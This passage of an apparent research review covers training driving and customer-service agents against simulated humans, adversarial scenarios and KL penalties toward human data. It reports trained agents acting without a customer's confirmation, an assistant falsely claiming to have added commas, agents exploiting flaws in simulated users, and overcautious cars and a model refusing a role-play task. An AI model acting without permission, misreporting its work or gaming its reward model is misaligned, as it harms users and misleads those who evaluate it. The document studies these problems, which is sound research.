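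where $P_{\text{traffic}}$ is the path's probability in ordinary traffic and $J$ is the trained car's score when it meets that path. A low $\tau$ makes the attacker pick the most damaging path almost every time, while a high $\tau$ makes its choices resemble ordinary traffic. As the trained car improves, the network also learns to propose paths that are harder for it.

The researchers trained cars in several kinds of traffic and tested all of them in ordinary replayed traffic and under four kinds of attack. CAT, one of the rival methods, chooses paths that are likely to cause a collision. The results in the table are averages over six reinforcement learning algorithms, with five training runs each.

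| Traffic in training | Crashes in ordinary traffic | Route completed in ordinary traffic | Crashes under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | 20.9% | 69.2% | 34.8% |
| Heuristic attacks | 20.1% | 68.2% | 30.8% |
| CAT | 18.3% | 72.0% | 30.3% |
| New method, fixed attacker | 16.7% | 71.9% | 28.1% |
| New method, learning attacker | 15.9% | 74.2% | 26.0% |

Training against the learning attacker improved ordinary driving as well as driving under attack. It also helped in dangerous scenes that the researchers selected from real recordings. When the other vehicles did not react, near misses fell from 85.1% with the replay-trained cars to 61.0%. Results were worse when the attacker chose paths almost at random. They were also worse when it always chose the most damaging path, probably because this overwhelmed the car early in training.

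Adversarial training can make a car overcautious. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) reports that a car trained with CAT, an adversarial method, collided in 18% of ordinary scenes, compared with 23% for a replay-trained car. But the CAT-trained car drove about 20% slower and completed 67% of its route, compared with 72% for the replay-trained car. The paper's own method, which increased the difficulty gradually, produced a car that drove faster and completed more of its route than either.

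Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, attribute overcaution partly to attacks that no driver could avoid, such as a car swerving into the trained car from the next lane. The trained car loses the same large number of points whatever it does, so it can't learn which reaction is better. They therefore add a condition to the search for damaging traffic:

$$\max_{\pi'} J(\pi'; h) \;\ge\; \delta,$$

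which means that at least one policy must be able to reach a minimum score $\delta$. In practice, they checked this with a rule-based driver that knew where every other vehicle was about to go, and trained the attacker to prefer attacks that this driver survived. Unavoidable attacks fell from about 4% of the total to 0.13%, while the average shortest time to a collision stayed at about 0.58 seconds.

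In ordinary traffic, the crash rate was 18.7% after training in log replay, 16.0% with CAT and 14.8% with avoidable attacks. The difference between the last two is within the variation between training runs, which is unsurprising because only 4% of CAT's attacks were unavoidable. Choosing scenes that the current policy would probably fail lowered the crash rate further, to 11.8%, and raised route completion to 79.3%.

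These gains probably have little to do with exploitation. The cars in the comparison group trained in log replay, where no other car brakes for them, so they had no overgenerous drivers to exploit. They lacked practice with dangerous situations. To find out whether attacks prevent exploitation, researchers could train one car among IDM drivers and another among IDM drivers who sometimes fail to brake, then test both among human drivers.

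### Customers whose replies go missing

Making a simulated customer more difficult usually changes several things at once, including what the customer knows, wants and says. An exploratory experiment in *Not Every User Says It All* trained one customer-service agent with gpt-oss-20b as the customer and another with the larger gpt-oss-120b. After four passes through the training tasks, each agent outscored the other with the customer it had trained with, by 3.9 and 8.8 points. After eight passes, this advantage had disappeared. The agent trained with the larger model outscored the other by 3.0 points with the smaller model as the customer, and both scored 44.1% with the larger one.

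If the early advantage had come from exploitation, it would normally have grown with more training. But each agent was trained only once, and scores varied by 3 to 10 points between rounds of testing, so both the early advantage and its reversal could be chance. The researchers concluded that changing the model's size is not a reliable way to make a simulated customer stronger or weaker.

They therefore kept gpt-oss-120b as the customer and hid some of its sentences from the agent. A program replaced each sentence in the customer's replies with "[inaudible]" with a probability of 20% or 40%. A customer might give an order number and ask for a refund to the original card, while the agent saw only the request for a refund. The customer's opening message always arrived in full. The simulated customer saw its own messages in full, with no sign that anything was missing.

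The researchers trained Qwen3.5 models with 2 and 4 billion parameters using GRPO, which samples several attempts at each task and reinforces those that score above average. The table shows success rates for the larger model on retail tasks from τ²-bench and on ToolWOZ, a set of booking tasks. The column headings give the share of sentences hidden during the test.

| Sentences hidden in training | τ²-bench: none | τ²-bench: 20% | τ²-bench: 40% | ToolWOZ: none | ToolWOZ: 20% | ToolWOZ: 40% |
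|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 46.7% | 40.5% | 32.0% | 77.3% | 72.6% | 69.0% |
| None | 53.9% | 51.0% | 41.2% | 85.5% | 80.5% | 74.6% |
| 20% | 45.1% | 39.2% | 40.2% | 84.0% | 82.4% | 77.1% |
| 40% | 47.1% | 42.2% | 39.2% | 85.9% | 80.5% | 74.8% |
| Mixture of 0%, 20% and 40% | 51.0% | 44.1% | 43.1% | 86.1% | 82.7% | 77.8% |
| Gradual rise from 0% to 40% | 52.9% | 44.1% | 42.2% | 86.5% | 80.1% | 75.4% |

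Hiding sentences in the test lowered every agent's success rate, and hiding them in training did not reliably help. The largest gain with 40% hidden was 3.2 points, for the mixture on ToolWOZ, but three training runs with identical settings can differ by 6.1 points. On τ²-bench, training with a fixed share of hidden sentences lowered the agent's success rate by 7 to 9 points with customers whose replies arrived in full.

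The evidence for the 2-billion-parameter model is less settled. On ToolWOZ with 40% hidden, it scored 63.7% after training on full replies and 62.1% after training on masked ones. The researchers later averaged three runs of training on masked replies, using separate tasks to pick the best saved copy from each, and got 72.0%. They did not repeat the training on full replies in the same way.

### Why asking more questions did not help

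When the researchers told the agent that replies might be incomplete, it asked for missing information about five times as often after a masked reply, but its success rate hardly changed. They also took 150 ToolWOZ conversations and continued each one in different ways from a point where something important seemed to have been lost. Restoring the missing text raised the average reward by 11.0 points. Asking the customer once to repeat the message recovered 41% of that gain, while asking after every masked reply recovered only 12%.

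A later check found that 45 of the 150 conversations were at least partly mislabelled. In the other 105, asking once recovered 25% of the gain. The researchers suggest that the agent's main difficulty is recognising which detail the task still needs.

Training on full replies also made the agent more likely to act without the customer's confirmation. When the program hid a customer's "yes" to a proposed action, the untrained agent asked again 74% of the time and went ahead 18% of the time. The trained agent went ahead 78% of the time. The reward depended only on whether the final database was correct, so it did not penalise the agent for acting without permission.

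### Giving credit to individual turns

GRPO gives every turn in a successful conversation the same credit, whether it is a useful question or a pointless repeated search. The researchers' alternative, STAGPO, has the agent write a private note before each action, listing what the task needs, what is missing and what its latest tool calls returned. The training program then searches different attempts at the same task for turns whose notes describe the same situation, and compares what happened afterwards.

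Let $R$ be an attempt's final reward and $k$ the number of turns left. A turn is worth $G = 0.95^{k} R$, so success counts for more when it comes sooner. STAGPO adds

$$\frac{G - \bar{G}}{\sigma}$$

to the turn's usual credit, where $\bar{G}$ is the average over the matching turns and $\sigma$ is the spread of rewards for the task. If two attempts ask which day the customer wants and later succeed, while a third books without asking and fails, the questions now earn more credit than the premature booking. The notes need not be correct, as long as attempts in the same situation produce matching ones.

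STAGPO agents first trained on 33 of the model's own successful conversations, so the fairest comparison is with GRPO agents that started with the same training. The table shows their success rates on ToolWOZ when the test hid 40% of sentences. The 2B figures are averages of two or three training runs, and each 4B figure comes from one run.

| Customer in training | 2B, GRPO | 2B, STAGPO | 4B, GRPO | 4B, STAGPO |
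|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full replies | 67.1% | 72.9% | 80.6% | 80.8% |
| 40% of sentences hidden | 62.5% | 76.8% | 77.2% | 81.5% |

Training on masked replies instead of full ones worsened results with GRPO but improved them slightly with STAGPO, by 3.9 points for the smaller model and 0.7 for the larger. Masked training itself therefore added little, and most of STAGPO's advantage came from learning from masked conversations without losing performance.

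The method also needs the initial 33 conversations. Without them, the smaller STAGPO agent scored 67.1%, below the 72.0% that GRPO reached without them. The notes alone did not help either, since an agent that wrote them but received ordinary credit scored 60.1%. On only 24 τ²-bench test tasks, STAGPO beat GRPO with the same preparation by 1.0 points for the smaller model and 5.2 for the larger. All the customers were simulated, and they marked omitted information with "[inaudible]", which real people do not do.

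### Difficult customers who still give every detail

In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, Shim, Song and colleagues (2025) built simulated customers with four difficult habits: asking for services the agent can't provide, drifting off topic, losing patience and sending incomplete messages. A separate program tracks which details the customer has given and makes sure the agent eventually receives all of them. If a message breaks off halfway, for example, the program marks the missing details as unsent so the customer will give them later. Like the personas in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, these customers keep their original goal.

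The habits lowered the success rates of most agents that had not trained with them. Drifting off topic lowered success the most, by an average of 29.1% relative to cooperative customers. On booking tasks, each habit alone lowered GPT-4.1-mini's success rate only slightly, from 92.7% to between 88.2% and 90.7%. When customers combined off-topic chat with incomplete messages, it fell to 76.1%.

Shim and colleagues then fine-tuned one copy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on conversations with cooperative customers and another on data with equal shares of the four difficult habits. The table gives their success rates on booking tasks.

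| Customer in the test | Trained on cooperative customers | Trained on difficult customers |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 91.6% | 93.5% |
| Asks for unavailable services | 61.2% | 85.7% |
| Drifts off topic | 83.1% | 87.4% |
| Impatient | 85.1% | 89.6% |
| Sends incomplete messages | 73.0% | 78.4% |

Training with difficult customers helped the agent with every kind of customer, including cooperative ones. The largest gain was with customers who asked for unavailable services, where the agent can learn a clear response: decline the request and complete the rest of the task.

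The contrast with masked replies suggests that difficulty is more useful when the agent still receives the information it needs, but the two experiments used different training methods. The Qwen model learned by imitating conversations, whereas the agents trained with masked replies learned mostly by trial and error. The difficult customers in the test came from the same simulator as those in training, and Shim and colleagues did not test the trained agents with people.

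### When difficulty helps

An agent can learn from a difficult human model only if some actions work better than others with that model and the training method can identify them. An avoidable cut-in meets both conditions, because braking in time prevents the crash and the reward follows within seconds. A car that will hit the agent no matter what the agent does fails the first condition. Masked replies often meet the first condition but fail the second, because a well-timed question can help but GRPO spreads the credit for it over the whole conversation.

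Developers can check the first condition before training, as Mei and colleagues did by testing whether an expert driver could survive each attack. For a simulated customer, a developer could have a capable agent attempt the task many times with the difficult version. If the agent almost never succeeds, the difficult version probably leaves out information that an agent needs, and training will mostly teach agents to give up or guess.

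To prevent exploitation, the difficulty has to stop the exploit from increasing the agent's reward. Hiding a customer's "yes" does not discourage an agent from acting without permission, since the customer still wants the action and the database still ends up correct. The agent would have a reason to wait for an answer if the customer sometimes said no and acting before a refusal lowered the reward.

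## Intervention studies: staying close to human data

Training with more simulated people, or more difficult ones, does not help if they all share an error. To address a shared error, developers need data from real people. They can fit the human model more closely to that data, which leaves the agent fewer errors to exploit, or they can keep the agent's behavior close to what people do, where the human model is usually most accurate.

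### A simulator trained on users' thoughts

Phan and colleagues took the first approach in October 2026 with MIMESIS, their simulator that shows thirteen observed habits. They built it in three stages from Qwen models with 4 and 9 billion parameters. In the first stage, the model learned from 21.2 million examples to predict the user's next message, much as Suh and colleagues' fine-tuned simulator did.

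Messages show what users write but not why. After training on messages alone, the simulator also nearly stopped reasoning before it answered, and its accuracy on one benchmark fell from 60.7% to 25.7%. The second stage therefore used 2,155 conversations in which users had reported why they sent each message and what they thought of the replies. The simulator learned to write such a private thought before each message, and the finished version scored 63.0% on the same benchmark.

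In the third stage, the simulator itself learned by reinforcement learning, on 24 kinds of task. One of these assigned it a habit, such as refusing to clarify, in a customer-service conversation. GPT-5.5 then scored the result:

$$r = \frac{2.0\,e + 1.5\,p + 1.0\,n + 0.5\,c}{5}$$

Here $e$ measures whether the habit appears, $p$ whether it appears at a suitable moment, $n$ whether the messages seem natural, and $c$ whether they fit the facts of the case. At first, the larger simulator often said that it was a frustrated customer instead of acting like one, which halved its reward. A third of these conversations had no assigned habit, so the simulator was also trained to act as an ordinary customer.

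The ratings come from GPT-5.5, not people, so the simulator may have learned what GPT-5.5 rates as a realistic difficult customer. The facts of the case count for only 10% of the reward, so a simulated customer who ignores them can still earn 90% of the maximum.

### Are the simulated customers as hard to serve?

To test whether simulated users make tasks too easy, Phan and colleagues ran the same GPT-5.5 agent on τ-bench with different users. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with real users, but 82.4% to 84.4% when one of three leading commercial models played the user. With ordinary Qwen models as the user, its success rate was 14.9 to 16.0 points lower than with real users. With models trained to simulate users, including MIMESIS, it was within 10.3 points of the rate with real users. On tasks of similar difficulty, the average error was 6.9 points with the larger MIMESIS model as the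 user and 18.8 points with GPT-5.5 as the user.

The 63.6% figure for real customers may not be a fair comparison. Zhou and colleagues reported the same figure, but their agent ran on GPT-5.2. If Phan and colleagues reused those conversations, some of the extra success with simulated users came from a stronger agent rather than from easier customers.

MIMESIS can also exaggerate a trait. In one retail task, a real participant playing a private person asked why the agent needed a name and postcode, then gave both. The larger MIMESIS model kept refusing to give them and finally asked for a transfer. An agent can't learn much from a simulated customer like this, because the agent fails whatever it does.

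### Agents trained with MIMESIS

Phan and colleagues then trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen agent with the same method, one with GPT-5.5 as the simulated user and the other with MIMESIS. The agent trained with MIMESIS scored higher with all nine held-out user models, by 1.46 to 4.55 points on average across eight kinds of task, three of which were absent from training. The table shows scores for three of the eight kinds of task, averaged over the simulated users.

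| Task | Untrained agent | Trained with GPT-5.5 | Trained with MIMESIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| FunctionGym (a puzzle) | 1.0 | 6.3 | 20.5 |
| Customer service (τ-bench) | 2.4 | 14.1 | 15.6 |
| PersuadeGym | 44.0 | 34.6 | 43.7 |
| Overall score, all eight tasks | 18.5 | 26.1 | 29.5 |

The PersuadeGym row leaves out Claude Opus 5, which refused to play the person being persuaded, so every agent scored zero with it.

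MIMESIS helped most with the puzzle. Its advantage was only about 1.4 points in customer service, where the researchers had compared the simulator with real people.

In PersuadeGym, the agent earns reward by changing the simulated user's opinion. Training with GPT-5.5 made the agent less persuasive with all eight other users, while training with MIMESIS left its average score almost unchanged. The agent trained with GPT-5.5 may have learned arguments that work mainly on GPT-5.5, which would be exploitation. Practice on the other tasks could also have made it less persuasive. The first explanation would be more likely if the agent's PersuadeGym score with GPT-5.5 rose during training.

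None of these agents was tested with people. Phan and colleagues write that transfer to human users "remains untested", and that simulators from different model families may share biases.

They also trained an agent with coaching notes, which a language model wrote using the simulator's private thoughts. This raised the overall score to 31.1. But those thoughts are the simulator's predictions of how a user would think, so the agent can learn the errors in them too.

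### How a KL penalty limits exploitation

Phan and colleagues trained their agents without a KL penalty, so only the simulator's reactions discouraged strange messages. With the penalty, an agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \big(r_t - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\big)\Big], \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)},$$

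where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the second sum covers every action $a$ available in the current situation. To keep an agent close to people, developers use a clone of human behaviour as the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so the penalty is large if the agent often does something that people rarely do.

For a single decision, the best policy under this penalty chooses each action with a probability proportional to

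$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\; e^{Q(a)/\beta},$$

where $Q(a)$ is the reward that the agent expects from the action. Suppose that people merge into a certain tight gap 1% of the time and otherwise wait. The merging car's driver model yields 95% of the time, so merging appears to be worth +0.45.

| Penalty strength $\beta$ | How often the car merges | Average score if real drivers yield 70% of the time | Average score if real drivers yield 95% of the time |
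|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | −2.30 | +0.45 |
| 0.05 | 98.8% | −2.27 | +0.44 |
| 0.1 | 47.6% | −1.10 | +0.21 |
| 0.2 | 8.7% | −0.20 | +0.04 |

A strong penalty prevents most of the harm from a wrong driver model, but also most of the benefit from a correct one. Taobao's limit on large actions involves a similar tradeoff but doesn't use a clone.

The penalty is smaller for an exploit that consists of ordinary behaviour. If people repeat a demand 30% of the time at a given point in a negotiation, an agent that always repeats it incurs a penalty of $\beta \log(1/0.3)$, or $1.2\beta$, compared with $4.6\beta$ for always merging into the tight gap. The stubborn negotiators trained by Lewis and colleagues used messages that people might plausibly write, so a penalty might not have stopped them.

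Some studies swap the two policies and use $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$. Suppose people never drive on the pavement, and a car starts doing so 5% of the time but otherwise drives like people. The penalty is infinite with the agent's policy first, but only $\log(1/0.95)$, or about 0.05, with the human policy first. The swapped version mainly penalizes an agent for giving up things that people do, and penalizes a rare trick less.

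### Why self-play produces unfamiliar conventions

An agent trained through self-play has no human model to exploit, and for some games this training is enough. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that in a balanced game between two players with directly opposed interests, sound self-play methods converge on a strategy that does not lose on average to any opponent. Self-play has no such guarantee in cooperative games, because partners can coordinate in many ways and people use only some of them.

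Cars that practise with copies of themselves can avoid collisions by all keeping left or all keeping right, and the reward doesn't favour the side that local drivers use. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, add that cars trained this way may drive closer together than human comfort and reaction times allow. When these cars meet human drivers, they fail because of distribution shift rather than exploitation, but a remedy similar to the one for exploitation applies. A penalty for departing from human behaviour gives them a reason to choose the local convention.

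### Diplomacy and Hanabi

Researchers tested this remedy with people in board and card games before it became common in driving research. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres and often need one another's support. Bakhtin and colleagues used the version without messages, in which players can signal their intentions only through their moves.

DORA, an earlier self-play agent, was superhuman in a two-player version of the game but did badly in the full game with anyone but copies of itself. Starting DORA's training from a clone of human players helped, but its play still drifted away from human conventions. The new method therefore applies a KL penalty both throughout training and when the agent plans its moves.

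For the other players, the program draws the strength of the penalty at random from a range, so the agent prepares for some who play much like the clone and others who pursue reward more freely. The agent itself plays with a weak penalty, which lets it expect human behaviour from others without copying human mistakes.

Two versions of the agent, Diplodocus, played in a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, always one at a time against six anonymous people. They had the two highest average scores among the 48 participants who played more than two games.

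Hanabi is a fully cooperative card game in which players see one another's cards but not their own, and give hints to build sequences worth up to 25 points. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a problem with the usual method, which trains an agent as a best response to a model that imitates human players. The imitation model has not learned how people would respond to a new convention, so its response is arbitrary. The agent may develop conventions that exploit those responses, and then confuse real partners so much that they quit.

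Their agent trains with a stronger human model and a penalty for unusual moves. During play, it also simulates what might follow each move, because a few simulated steps are often enough to reveal a disastrous mistake. Expert players did better with this agent than with a plain best response to a clone. In a separate experiment with strangers of varied skill, it outperformed human experts. Both experiments used real people, but they do not show how much the penalty contributed, because the agent differed from the plain best response in three ways.

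### Thirty minutes of human driving

Cornelisse and Vinitsky cloned human drivers from 30 minutes of Waymo recordings and used the clone as the reference for self-play. They then placed one trained car at a time among replayed vehicles in 10,000 unfamiliar scenes.

| Training | Reached its goal | Left the road | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning only | 44.0% | 19.1% | 14.4% |
| Self-play | 67.4% | 7.0% | 27.3% |
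| Self-play with penalty | 76.3% | 9.3% | 14.7% |
| Among replayed cars | 71.7% | 10.3% | 19.5% |
| Among replayed cars with penalty | 72.7% | 11.9% | 11.4% |

The penalty almost halved the collision rate after self-play, to 14.7%. It also reduced the dependence on familiar partners. Without the penalty, the collision rate was 18.4 percentage points higher among replayed vehicles than among copies of the trained car. The penalty reduced this gap to 8.3 points. But 14.7% is still very high, and training directly among replayed vehicles with the penalty lowered the rate further.

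*SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) used a much better reference model, a version of SMART with extra fine-tuning in simulation. The reference model sees the whole scene, while the policy in training sees only its surroundings. The policy scored 0.741 on Waymo's realism scale, compared with 0.710 for plain self-play and 0.716 for self-play with a penalty based on a simple clone. Its collision rate hardly changed, at 3.6% compared with 3.8%.

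The realism result is less impressive than it looks, because the penalty rewards similarity to a model of recorded driving and the benchmark measures similarity to recorded driving. Chang and colleagues show that the benchmark can mislead. It gave a lower score to a car that legally drove straight on where the recorded driver had turned into a car park, and it can reward a policy for repeating errors in the recordings. Their policy is mainly meant as a driver model for testing other software. It simulates about nine times as many scenes per second as SMART, so keeping an agent close to human behaviour can also produce a better human model.

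*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, June 2026) extended self-play to 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving. A car earned 1 point for reaching its goal and lost 1 for colliding or leaving the road. The table shows how well the car drove among replayed road users. A collision counts as the car's fault if the car was moving towards a vehicle in front of it.

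| Human driving used for the clone | Collisions at fault | All collisions | Left the road | Reached the goal without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no penalty) | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

With 30 minutes of data, at-fault collisions fell by two thirds, but total collisions fell only from 2.7% to 2.0% because collisions that were not the car's fault rose from 0.6% to 1.3%. The car had become slower, taking an average of 6.4 seconds per scene instead of 3.8, and replayed vehicles can't brake for a slower car. The share of scenes the car completed without failure stayed the same.

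But the remaining at-fault collisions were milder. The share that changed the car's velocity by more than 15 mph fell from 23.3% to 2.0%. The researchers also saw the car keep larger gaps, cut in less and yield at junctions.

On 200 difficult scenes, the penalty raised the share completed without failure from 90.8% to 93.1% among replayed vehicles, but made little difference among IDM cars (89.3% and 89.0%). Cornelisse and colleagues tested only in simulation and say it is unclear how far these results carry over to real roads.

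The 30-minute figure also leaves out some human data. The clone learned from 30 minutes of driving, but self-play took its road maps, starting positions and destinations from up to 50,000 nine-second recorded scenes, or 125 hours of traffic.

### Short simulations from real situations

The simulation lemma is a reason to keep simulations short. With an error of 1% per step, the combined gap is at most 4.5 points for ten simulations of ten steps each, all starting from real situations, and at most 49.5 points for a single simulation of 100 steps.

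Cornelisse and colleagues' simulations began from recorded scenes and lasted at most 15 seconds, during which the cars drove among copies of themselves. Increasing the number of scenes from 10 to 50,000, with the same 30-minute clone, still reduced at-fault collisions with replayed vehicles from 14% to 0.7%. The experiment did not vary the length of the simulations, so it does not show whether shorter ones would have helped.

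Short simulations also have drawbacks. They can end before the agent sees the consequences of an action. For example, a customer might accept a poor answer and complain ten messages later. And because the simulations start from situations people have already been in, they give the agent little practice in situations that only it would create.

### Penalties for uncertainty

A KL penalty discourages unusual actions even where the human model predicts their results well, while an uncertainty penalty discourages actions whose results the model can't predict reliably. A developer can fit several human models to the same data and maximise $r - \lambda u$, where $u$ measures how much their predictions disagree and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. *Model-Predictive Policy Learning with Uncertainty Regularization for Driving in Dense Traffic* (2019) applies an uncertainty penalty to driving.

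The same idea worked for Coste and colleagues, who used ensembles of reward models with synthetic raters. If a shop has tried unusual rankings on random customers, as Taobao did, its customer models may agree about those rankings, and an agent could then use them.

Models can agree and still be wrong, though. If they are all fitted to merges that human drivers chose to make, they may all predict that the other driver yields 95% of the time. That rate would be wrong for a car that merges in front of everyone, and more recordings of such human merges would only make the models agree on it more closely.

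### Refitting the human model

Developers can also update the human model as the agent changes. Hu and colleagues did a version of this in Hanabi. They started with a clone of human players, had it search for better moves while staying close to the original clone, trained a new model on the resulting games, and then repeated the process with the new model. Playing with a copy of itself, the original clone scored 19.7 points, while the final model scored 21.8 to 22.7, depending on how closely it was constrained to follow human play.

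The new model represents skilled players better, but it learned from generated games, so it contains no new evidence about how people respond to the agent's own conventions. To get that evidence, developers would need to record people playing with the partly trained agent and refit the model on those recordings.

Collecting the data for the merging car in real traffic would expose drivers to bad merges, so a developer would need a safe method, such as a driving simulator with human participants.

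### What closeness to people costs

A policy tied to human data can copy human errors, but training with reward can correct some of them. When Cornelisse and Vinitsky replayed the recorded drivers' actions in their simulator, the cars left the road more than 12% of the time, partly because the data were noisy. Cars trained with the penalty left the road 2% to 4% of the time in the training scenes. In the 2026 study, the 30-minute clone completed 37% of scenes without failure, while the car trained with it completed 97%.

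In both studies, cars trained with the penalty still left the road more often than cars trained by self-play alone. Errors that the reward does not cover are harder to remove. For example, if the recorded drivers often exceed the speed limit and the reward ignores speeding, the penalty encourages the car to speed too.

A penalty strong enough to prevent exploitation may also prevent a real improvement, as it does for the merging car when drivers do yield 95% of the time. Developers therefore have to choose its strength by experiment. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) compares Hanabi agents that differ only in the strength of the penalty. One of its tests pairs each agent with the clone that served as the reference. This favours agents that stay close to the clone, so developers need games with people to determine how strong the penalty should be.

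A drawback of more faithful human models is that they also reproduce people's failure to notice mistakes. In one conversation that Phan and colleagues examined, an assistant falsely told an English learner that it had added missing commas, and the learner thanked it. When MIMESIS played the learner, it also accepted the explanation, while three leading commercial models in the same role pointed out the error. MIMESIS was the more realistic user, but rewarding an assistant for MIMESIS's approval would not discourage this mistake.
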